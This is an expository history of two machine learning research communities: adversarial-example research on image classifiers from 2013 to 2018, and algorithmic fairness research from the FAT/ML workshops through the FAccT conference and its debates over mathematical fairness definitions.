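The papers by Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups both appeared at ICLR, a general machine learning conference. Carlini and Wagner came from computer security. They attacked defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They built one attack for each of the three norms, and all three succeeded every time. They justified the norms only briefly, saying that most existing work had used one of the three. They did not judge which was best, and they left the search for a better measure to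 future research.

Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, recounts that the authors planned to submit the paper to AISec, a dedicated workshop, in 2016 because the attack was so simple that they did not think it impressive. When AISec postponed its deadline, they noticed that Euro S&P, a more respected conference, had one a few days later, and submitted the paper there instead. One reviewer said it was not a security paper and told them to try a machine learning venue. Others found no real insights in it, and the conference rejected it. The paper appeared in 2017 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading security conference, and by 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper from any computer security conference.

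Carlini credits the paper with making the three distances canonical. Some earlier authors had never defined what they meant by "close", and others had used strange distance functions, while this paper presented one attack that worked for all the common measures. This is an author's recollection after six years, and the 2016 text already describes the three norms as widely used, so the paper probably turned a common habit into a convention. Carlini also attributes most of the paper's success to luck and timing, and says someone else would have done it just as well. If so, the convention did not depend on this paper or on where it was published. The paper might have had less prestige at a workshop, but AISec's reviewers would have been more likely to notice that it cited none of the older work.

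Mądry and colleagues contributed a definition, a training method and a public test. Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the limit and takes repeated small steps that increase the loss, returning to within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several pictures, and the final losses were similar. This suggested that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and that a network trained against this one would also resist the others. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, their MNIST network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried on it. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly with a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

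In *mnist challenge* (2017), the laboratory invited anyone to beat its own attacks. Entrants received the code and the design of the network but not its trained weights. They emailed in 10,000 altered digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the laboratory tested them and published the best results on a leaderboard. The first outside entry is dated 29 June 2017, one day after the laboratory's initial entries. A second contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), followed the same format with a limit of 8. The organisers hoped that later work on defences would also adopt the format.

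All this happened before the paper appeared at ICLR in 2018, through a preprint, a code repository and a web page. These also made the small-perturbation problem easy to work on. A student could download a network, a perturbation limit and a list of scores to beat, while anyone who preferred a different kind of attack had to build all of that first. David described the same kind of advantage for QWERTY. The contests fixed one norm and one limit for each dataset, although Mądry and colleagues had not meant to settle how distance should be measured. Their formula allows any set of changes, and they called better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

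*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest event of 2017, a competition at NIPS. Google Brain, a research group at Google, announced the competition in May, a month before Mądry's preprint, so its rules cannot have come from that paper. It had one track for defences, one for attacks that caused any error, and one for attacks that had to produce a chosen wrong label. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new photographs. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, and running it took 100 machines in Google's cloud.

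For each batch of photographs, the organisers' software randomly chose an L∞ limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on how far an attack could change any pixel value. After each attack, the software moved any value beyond the limit back to it before passing the picture to the defences. Entrants therefore could not win by rotating or shifting a photograph, because the software would have undone most of the change. Because the contest accepted only small perturbations, entrants worked on them without anyone having to argue that they were the right problem.

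The scoring followed the formal definition less closely. Defences were ranked by their average accuracy over all the attacks, although a real attacker would choose the one that works best. A team from Tsinghua University won the defence track with an average accuracy of 95%, but only 12% against the most damaging attack. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 54%, came 24th. The organisers calculated and reported these worst-case figures after the contest. They also noted that networks trained to resist small changes might still fail when somebody makes large changes to the background.

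A general conference hosted this contest, and a company provided the staff, machines and rules. The L∞ limit came from the organisers' own earlier work. Goodfellow, who helped to run the contest, had co-written the 2013 paper and argued for the limit in 2014. The next year Alexey Kurakin, the lead organiser, joined the team behind *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018).

### Whether any attacker plays by these rules

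By 2018 some of the people who had spread this framing were criticising it. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow and most of them at Google Brain, reviewed defence papers that claimed to improve security. Well over fifty of these papers followed what the group called the standard rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture from the test data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. The group then looked for real attackers who face this restriction, and sorted the possible constraints on an attacker into five kinds.

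| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops the video of a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Someone on a banned list wears a disguise that fools the cameras without alarming the guards |
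| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer designs an image from scratch around an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The standard rules come closest to the first row, the only one without an example, but even there they fit poorly because norms are a bad guide to what people notice. In the other rows, an attacker who can't succeed with a tiny change will make a large one or start from a different input. For example, a pirated boxing match can be cropped oddly because its viewers don't mind. Many papers had mentioned attacks on road signs, in which a slightly altered stop sign causes a self-driving car to crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

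They also described a test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on such pictures. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. On average, an attacker would need about 8 attempts against the robust network and about 21 against the ordinary one.

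Another test used Mądry's MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change background pixels by any amount while leaving the digit intact, and accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at random angles also worked, usually within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network. The network was never meant to resist such changes, so this was not a flaw in Mądry's result, but it does show that the standard rules give little protection against an attacker who ignores them.

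Goodfellow co-wrote this paper but had a more favourable view of the problem, set out a month earlier in a keynote at a workshop on deep learning security at the 2018 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In the keynote, Goodfellow called the norm ball (the set of all images within ε of a given image) a toy game and the "drosophila" of the subject, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. Goodfellow considered the game interesting for basic research because it was clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

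The case for using small perturbations as a toy problem is that they make classifiers easier to test. An attacker can submit any picture, but a researcher can score the classifier only on pictures whose correct label is known, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If an attack changes a labelled picture only slightly, the researcher can assume that the original label still applies. On this view, the limit on changes should be as large as possible without altering the correct answer, even if the changes are visible, so that the test covers more pictures. The limit cannot be too large because, as Mądry and colleagues observed, an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half the available range can turn any picture uniform grey.

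The same reasoning supports preferring L∞, at least for digits. Goodfellow added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to an image of a 4. The noisy image was still a 4, but its L2 distance from the original was 4.8, while the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart. Any L2 limit wide enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn some 4 into a 9. Under L∞, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair 0.76, so a limit between those values would allow the noise without letting an attacker turn one digit into another.

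The 2014 paper already contains part of this defence, since it describes copying labels from nearby points. It is much harder to find the problem described as a toy in the papers that came between. The report on the NIPS competition, with Goodfellow as second author, introduces adversarial examples as a security concern, and Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were within reach. A newcomer reading these papers in 2017 could easily have mistaken the toy problem for the real one.

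The fruit fly comparison also depends on results carrying over to other cases. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea would solve the toy game and also work outside it, but he conceded that this had not happened. The best defences directly optimised the score, and they did not hold up outside the norm ball. Carlini's reflection gives another reason to study restricted attacks. They are harder, so anyone who can succeed with a tiny change can also succeed with a large one. That is a good argument for developing attacks this way, but it does not apply to defences, because a network that resists every tiny change may still fail on a large one.

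The two sides therefore disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both held that the norm ball did not describe real attackers and wanted more realistic tests. They differed on whether the problem had enough scientific value to justify so many people working on it. The framing had spread through general conferences, a security conference and preprints, but one of its originators gave the keynote on its limitations at a specialised workshop.

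### Who got the credit

The deep learning papers also came to be seen as the start of the field. Carlini and Wagner wrote that Szegedy's group first noticed adversarial examples in image classification, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits that group with the first observation. This is defensible in a narrow sense, because Biggio and colleagues had altered a digit visibly, and nobody before Szegedy's group had shown that deep networks fail on changes people can barely see. But it is easy to mistake the first observation of this effect for the start of the whole field. Carlini notes that people sometimes read the 2016 paper as an introduction to the field, although it leaves out the work before 2014.

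Which group was first is less clear than the citations suggest. Goodfellow describes the two groups' gradient attacks as concurrent work. Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's, but Goodfellow's first written record of Szegedy's finding is an email from 2012. The two groups' work differed mostly in subject. By Goodfellow's account, image classifiers before about 2013 made so many ordinary mistakes that hardly anyone was interested in a few more under attack. Once classifiers began to match people on standard tests, a failure on a nearly identical picture was surprising. Carlini likewise recalls that earlier papers had done very similar things to older kinds of classifier, and that deep networks made the topic exciting.

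This is good evidence that the success of deep learning was a common cause. It brought in the researchers, gave them image datasets they already knew how to use, and made the newer papers the obvious ones to cite. The older community had held meetings for years without gaining a comparable audience. Goodfellow briefly acknowledged its work in his keynote. The timeline of defences in the 2018 slides begins in 2013, with the 2004 spam paper by Dalvi and colleagues in a parenthesis underneath.

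## The fairness workshops and their mathematical definitions, 2014 to 2017

Fairness research also had an older community, but this time the newcomers invited its members to their meetings. The older researchers called their subject discrimination-aware data mining, and later authors usually trace it to a 2008 paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) recall in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that for years few papers appeared on the topic. The early researchers mostly used logical rules to look for discrimination. They also knew that a bank cannot prevent discrimination by deleting race from its records, because a program can often predict race from other entries, such as a postcode. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) cite the 2008 paper for this point in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

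In 2012 Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and three colleagues published *Fairness Through Awareness*, which required a program to treat similar people similarly. Their definition uses a distance d(x, x′), which measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. The two people's chances of any outcome may differ by at most that distance. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance of between 70% and 90%. In a lecture abstract on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's Warren Center, Dwork argues that fair classification requires more information about people. Hardt and colleagues later conceded that a suitable distance can be hard to find. Mathematics cannot settle, for example, how much a gap in somebody's employment history should count.

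### The first workshop

Hardt, by then at IBM Research, and Solon Barocas of Princeton University organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), held on 12 December 2014 at the NIPS conference in Montreal. Early that year President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of big data. In the report that followed, the White House warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended them to, and called for more technical expertise and research to prevent this. Hardt and Barocas wrote in their proposal, in the workshop book of NIPS (2014), that their workshop "takes up this call".

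In their workshop proposal, the organizers asked machine learning researchers how a classifier could be accurate without discriminating, and asked, "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" They also asked how to make classifiers easy to interpret, whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows its criteria, and how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy. They promised speakers from policy and law and a discussion of normative issues, but all the questions they listed lent themselves to technical answers.

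Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who was writing a book on the subject, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). O'Neil missed the first two talks because of cancelled flights, and reported on five others:

- Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian defined precisely when a dataset no longer reveals which group a person belongs to. One of their remedies was to replace each person's score with a rank within that person's own group, so that the top tenth of women and the top tenth of men look the same to the program.
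- Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records with which an organisation could prove that it had applied the same algorithm to everyone.
- Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created simulated web users who differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the men far more advertisements for coaching towards highly paid jobs. Savage (2016), in *When Computers Stand in the Schoolhouse Door*, gives the counts for one such advertisement as 1,852 for the men and 318 for the women.
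- Hanna Wallach wanted social scientists to work alongside machine learning researchers. Wallach later published the talk as *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*.
- David Robinson and Harlan Yu described their work with civil rights groups and policymakers in Washington.

Two of these talks presented mathematical or cryptographic methods, one reported an experiment, and two were about social science and policy. Participants in the policy discussion agreed that politicians respond to stories, especially ones with innocent victims. They also agreed that researchers needed some stories of their own, and journalists published one seventeen months later.

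### The series from 2015 to 2017

The second workshop, at ICML in July 2015, was more technical. The programme of ICML (2015) lists eight talks and a panel. Nick Diakopoulos spoke about algorithmic accountability in journalism. Judging by their titles, the other seven talks were technical, and none was about law. Three came from data mining, including one by Salvatore Ruggieri, an author of the 2008 paper. The remaining four covered ways of building fair classifiers and the accuracy lost in making them fair. Studying that loss means treating fairness as a constraint on an otherwise ordinary prediction problem, which is also how the 2014 proposal had described it.

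The organisers of the *3rd Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, held in New York in November 2016, invited four-page, non-archival papers. Their stated goal was to explore these issues "with computationally rigorous methods", but only two of the call's seven questions on fairness were about techniques and formal definitions. Three were about law, including whether researchers could improve on the 80% rule, a US guideline that an employer should select applicants from each group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. The last two were about who decides what counts as fair and whether there are dangers in turning fairness into a computational problem, so the organisers had themselves raised the main objection to the mathematical framing.

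All six organisers of the 2016 workshop had organised or spoken at the first one, and 8 of the 13 programme committee members had taken part in 2014 or 2015. So the status hierarchy formed early, though it included the older data mining researchers from the second meeting onwards. Most committee members were computer scientists.

The fourth workshop followed in 2017. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017), written for a data mining conference in Halifax that August, returned to the question of who decides what is fair and suggested ways to involve a broader community. The next year's call (FAT/ML, 2018) addressed policymakers as well as researchers and practitioners, and mentioned "ethical, legal, and technical challenges". The organisers broadened their language over time, but the definitions that later researchers adopted date from the more technical years.

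### Three definitions

Most of these definitions are group fairness metrics, which require a statistic to be equal across social groups. Let A be a person's group, Ŷ the program's decision and Y the true outcome. For a loan, Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves it, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay.

*Demographic parity* requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

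Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections that Dwork's group had made to demographic parity, the rule that a bank must approve the same share of applicants from each group. A bank could satisfy the rule by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. The rule can also forbid perfectly accurate decisions. If 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 50 of 100 in another, a bank that lends to exactly those people violates the rule.

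*Equalised odds*, the alternative that Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must people who would default. The perfect bank in the example meets this condition. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people who would repay.

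*Calibration* concerns the meaning of a score S. Among people with the same score, the same share of each group should turn out to have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) for every score s.

This criterion is older than the workshops. Researchers in educational and psychological testing had long used it to check tests for bias.

Hardt and colleagues applied the metrics to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to see how much each would reduce a lender's profit. Their hypothetical lender broke even when 82% of borrowers repaid, and it could set a different cut-off score for each racial group.

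| Rule for the lender | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds reduces the lender's profit because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose scores are least informative. Hardt and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since a lender that loses money from poor predictions has a reason to improve them. Anyone who knows people's scores, groups and outcomes can compute the new cut-offs without retraining the model.

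### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. They counted any score above 4 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score.

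Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups, a criterion called predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, a group of criminologists, made a similar defence by showing that the scores were calibrated. The figures in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) show that both sides were right about the numbers. The first three rows of the table come from that paper, and the fourth is calculated from them.

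| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| High-risk label, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a high-risk label | about 62% | about 59% |

Chouldechova explained the conflict with a single equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

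Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people the program labels high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders it labels low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it labels high risk. The equation holds for any yes-or-no classifier because it follows from these definitions.

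Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the program labels 350 of them high risk. Those 350 are 60% of everyone with the label, so about 233 people who do not reoffend also receive it, or 47% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, 200 people reoffend and the program labels 140 of them high risk, along with about 93 of the 800 non-reoffenders, or 12%. Non-reoffenders in the first group are therefore four times as likely to be labeled high risk, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups.

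The program could equalise the false positive rates at 12% and keep the PPV at 0.6 in both groups, but only by missing 82.5% of the reoffenders in the first group instead of 30%. If base rates differ and the PPV is the same, the false positive rates, the false negative rates or both must differ between the groups. The equation does not determine which of them differ or by how much, so it does not show that the particular imbalance in COMPAS was unavoidable.

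In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores instead of labels. Their first condition was a stricter form of calibration, in which 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second was that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third was the same for non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

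A short calculation shows why. Under this form of calibration, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. If x is the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups have the same x and y but base rates of 50% and 20%, x must equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem also applies to risk estimates people make without a computer.

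Chouldechova also showed how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a court gave 12 months in prison to every defendant labelled high-risk and no prison time to the rest, the average sentence among people who would not have reoffended would be 5.4 months for black defendants and 2.8 months for white defendants. The gap in false positive rates remained when Chouldechova compared defendants charged with minor offences who had similar criminal records.

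### Whether the workshop or the news story set the agenda

Researchers were trying to define fairness mathematically before the ProPublica article and before the FAT/ML workshop. Dwork's group, which included Hardt, proposed a definition in 2012. Hardt then co-founded the workshop, whose organizers asked for formal fairness properties in their first call, a year and a half before the article. The meetings gave this approach a name, an annual audience and a list of open questions.

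There is strong evidence that ProPublica's article led researchers to the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable scores. The conflict does not appear among the questions in the 2014 call or in the titles of the 2015 talks. Kleinberg and colleagues posted their theorem in September 2016, and Chouldechova posted the equation in October. In January 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as Chouldechova in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). The three groups found nearly the same result within eight months of the article, and all of them cited ProPublica. None of their members organised the 2016 workshop or appeared on its published committee list.

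Only one of the three papers has a visible connection to the workshop. Chouldechova's short version names no venue, but it is dated 24 October 2016, four days before the workshop's deadline for final papers, so it was probably a workshop paper. It stated that a calibrated score always makes high-risk labels equally reliable across groups. The longer version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) corrects this. If most of the high-risk people in one group score 9 and most in the other score 5, the two sets of high-risk people will reoffend at different rates, even though each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. Non-archival workshops are useful for this kind of revision, although nothing shows that the meeting prompted it. The longer version appeared in the journal *Big Data*, for which several of the workshop's organisers had been editing a special issue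 on social and technical trade-offs.

Equalised odds is the idea most likely to have come from the workshop's own circle. Hardt and colleagues begin with the White House reports and use credit as their example. But their paper is dated five months after ProPublica's article and mentions recent "analyses of common risk scores", so the controversy may have influenced it. They presented it in the main programme at NIPS in 2016, to a larger audience than a workshop could offer.

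Growth also followed ProPublica's article more closely than the founding of the workshop. The workshop's second meeting had only four contributed talks. In October 2018, Chouldechova and Roth wrote that academic interest had exploded over the previous two years. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) calls ProPublica's finding perhaps the most significant discovery of its kind. The article cannot account for all the growth, because banks, police forces and courts were also adopting machine learning during these years.

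Outside events therefore had more influence than the workshop on when the field grew and which problem it worked on first. The organisers named one such event, the White House review, as their reason for meeting. The workshop probably had more influence on the form of the answers. When ProPublica's story appeared, a group of computer scientists had already spent two years asking for formal definitions, and the best-known academic replies to the story were theorems. Researchers could instead have responded by studying how judges use risk scores, or whether courts should use them at all.

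### The case for the mathematics, and against it

The definitions clarified the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica and Northpointe had each shown that its own criterion supported its position, and more data would not have brought them closer. Once researchers had written both criteria down, it was clear that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires and that no imperfect score could satisfy both criteria when base rates are unequal. This impossibility result gives courts and companies a reason to state which errors they consider worse. In *two clarifications* (2017), O'Neil called the result unsurprising because there is no reason to expect several different mathematical constraints to be compatible. That is a reasonable mathematical point, but the public argument had gone on for months without either side making the incompatibility explicit.

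Formal definitions also gave newcomers something to work on. Jeremy Kun, a mathematician who spoke at the 2015 workshop, explained the attraction in *what does it mean for an algorithm to be fair* (2015). The developer of a policing algorithm in Chicago had defended it by saying it did not use racial information. Kun thought the developer should have to prove that it did not discriminate, but no such proof was possible without an accepted definition. US law did not provide one, since courts decide case by case, and Kun wrote that "a mathematician can't make progress with that". With a definition, a student who knew no discrimination law could prove a theorem or improve an algorithm. Group metrics were also practical, because an outsider can compute them for a commercial score such as COMPAS, whose workings are secret.

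This convenience comes with a limitation, which Hardt and colleagues demonstrated in their paper with two imaginary lenders. The first uses an applicant's race directly to improve its predictions, which looks like profiling. The second uses only wealth, which differs between races but does determine who repays. The numbers were chosen so that race, score and repayment are related in exactly the same way in both cases. No metric that depends only on these three quantities can distinguish the lenders, even though a court might judge them very differently. Hardt and colleagues concluded that neither satisfying nor violating their metric proves whether a system is fair.

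The metrics also depend on the recorded outcome being accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to biased records. Hardt and colleagues warned that the outcome data might be biased and needed scrutiny by people who know the field. That scrutiny could not come from a theorem about error rates or from a workshop where seven of the eight talks were technical.

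Some of the people who developed the definitions shared these doubts. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Guerzhoy's 2019 lecture slides, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, attribute to Hardt a list of the dangers of "math snobbery", including doing technical work without understanding its social context and justifying an approach by the mathematics it involves. Critics later put much more emphasis on these doubts, but the definitions remained in use. *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, still listed the papers by Dwork's and Hardt's groups among the early work that defined the field. It also raised the question of whether such metrics suit models that generate text and images.

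## The fairness conference and the dispute over its agenda, 2018 to 2026

In February 2018 the fairness workshops grew into a conference. The organisers first named it FAT*, with the asterisk as a wildcard, and renamed it FAccT, for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, after the 2020 meeting. According to FAccT's press release, over 450 people were due to attend the first meeting, a two-day event at New York University's law school with 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. The organisers wanted to bring technical researchers together with lawyers, social scientists and policymakers. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, who directed a data privacy laboratory at Harvard, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor.

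People from the workshops ran the new conference. Barocas, who had founded the workshops with Hardt, was general chair. Friedler, a speaker in 2014, co-chaired the programme committee, and two other speakers from that year, Kroll and Venkatasubramanian, handled the press. The committee gave two best-paper awards, one to Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson for a technical paper on how much accuracy a yes-or-no classifier loses when it has to be fair. Chouldechova and three co-authors won the other for a case study of a program that scores calls to a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania. Friedler said the second paper, which combined statistics with social context, was the type of work the organisers hoped to encourage.

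In 2019 the conference affiliated with the ACM. Its papers, unlike those of the workshops, were archival unless the authors chose otherwise. The 2020 meeting, in Barcelona, had separate tracks for law and social science. It also had sessions for criticism of the field itself, called CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness, and Transparency).

### Five traps

The best-known criticism of the mathematical approach came from people who were running the conference. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that fairness is a property of whole social systems, such as courts and labour markets, and not of a program described only by its inputs and outputs. They named five traps for researchers who forget that a program is only one part of such a system. danah boyd was a general chair that year, according to FAccT's committee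 page, and the co-authors included Friedler and Venkatasubramanian.

The *framing trap* is to model too little of the system that is supposed to be fair. In many American courts, a program scores defendants before trial and a judge decides whether to release them. Suppose the program recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. If judges overrule it and release 15 of the 30 in one group and 5 of the 30 in the other, they detain 15% of the first group and 25% of the second, so the court's decisions do not satisfy demographic parity.

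Computer scientists value code they can reuse anywhere, and this leads them into the *portability trap* of applying a definition of fairness in a setting it doesn't suit. A definition that suits hiring may not suit a criminal court. When an employer screens applications, letting an unsuitable applicant through leads to one unnecessary interview, while rejecting a suitable one ends that person's chance at the job. In court, the worse mistake may be to label a harmless person dangerous. There is no mathematical way to choose between definitions that weigh these errors differently.

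The *formalism trap* is mistaking a formula for the full meaning of fairness. One example was a measure, based on the 80% rule, that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had themselves helped to develop. In American law, falling below 80% is only the first step in a case. The employer can reply that the selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less. The employer's reason also matters, since firing someone is illegal if the reason is race but may be legal otherwise.

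Introducing a program can also change how people behave, which Selbst and colleagues call the *ripple effect trap*. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. They may also come to care more about what the score measures. A risk score bears mainly on keeping dangerous people locked up, which is one of seven purposes of punishment that Selbst and colleagues list; others include deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. Finally, researchers who start from a technology fall into the *solutionism trap* if they never ask whether anyone should build it.

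Selbst and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using mathematics, but recommended defining the problem to include both technical elements and at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision. This is sensible but hard to turn into a research programme, because it leaves open which social element to include, and a study of one county's judges is difficult to compare with a study of another's. The older approach had an advantage regardless of which approach was right, because a student could use a group fairness metric and a public dataset to get comparable results in an afternoon.

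The paper also uses a theory from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker to explain how a field can get stuck. While a technology is new, different groups disagree about what problem it should solve. Pinch and Bijker call the end of this disagreement closure, and it can happen because people have redefined the problem to fit an existing solution. Selbst and colleagues thought that fairness research was still open in 2019, but feared that researchers would come to agree that a system is fair if it contains a mathematical model of fairness. Closure of this kind differs from lock-in because people may no longer see any alternative after the problem has been redefined.

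The conference had already begun to change its rules. In its strategic plan, FAccT (2019) defined its core topic as the "sociotechnical problems associated with computational decision-making systems" and excluded work that did not engage deeply with the social side of a problem. Taken literally, that exclusion covers a new theorem about error rates with no application. The executive committee agreed the plan on 15 January 2019, two weeks before Selbst and colleagues presented their paper in Atlanta, so the plan was not a reaction to the presentation. More likely, people in the same small circle had come to similar views and expressed them in both documents. The law and social science tracks and the CRAFT sessions followed a year later.

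### Four years of papers

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) examined all 224 papers in the conference's proceedings from 2018 to 2021, including 38 abstracts of non-archival work. Three of the five authors had long been involved with research in this field, and one was Jon Kleinberg, whose theorem on conflicting fairness conditions dates from 2016. They acknowledged starting out convinced that the conference needed more varied topics, politics and methods.

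They first classified the papers by hand. They took fairness, accountability and transparency as starting categories, drew subtopics from the calls for papers, and then tried the scheme on a fifth of the corpus, which led them to add a category for long-term impact. A paper could belong to several categories.

| Topic | Share of papers | Most common subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | Discrimination between groups |
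| Transparency | 26% | Explaining what a model does |
| Accountability | 26% | Professional codes and standards |
| Long-term impact | 17% | Trust and disinformation |
| Other, such as privacy | 31% | |

Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes across social groups, and few considered whether a procedure was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, with little on regulation or enforcement. Laufer and colleagues classed 61% of all papers as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social science or arts, and 10% as law, again counting some papers in more than one category.

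These are totals for the whole period. To look for change over time, the group used a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It ignores word order and treats each paper as a mixture of topics. The group set the number of topics at 22 and named each one based on its most typical words. They dropped one topic made up of words such as "may" and "possibly". Four of the remaining topics concerned fairness, including one that featured "parity", "protected" and "sensitive" and another that featured "optimal" and "cost".

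Fairness and machine learning dominated the proceedings in every year. Accountability grew each year but remained a smaller topic. Law, social science and ethics also grew, and the 2021 papers made them one of the most prevalent themes overall. The yearly figures show the direction of these changes but not their size, because Laufer and colleagues subtracted each topic's four-year average and divided by its standard deviation. A topic that rose from 1% to 2%, 3% and 4% of the text therefore has the same yearly figures as one that rose from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%.

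They also mapped the citations among the FAccT papers, the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. An algorithm divided this network into communities whose members cite one another more than they cite outsiders. Because each citation database was incomplete, they ran the analysis on two. One of the largest communities covered fairness in machine learning, and its most cited paper was the one in which Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds. Another large one covered social science, ethics and accountability, and its most cited paper was by Selbst and colleagues. By 2021, then, the conference's authors were drawing on two bodies of work, one centred on definitions of fairness and another on criticism of those definitions.

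Laufer and colleagues emailed a questionnaire about these issues to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied (6.5%). Respondents were self-selected, and the mailing list left out people who had only attended the conference or had only submitted papers that it rejected. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The answers therefore show what some insiders thought, but the percentages may not hold for the conference's members as a whole.

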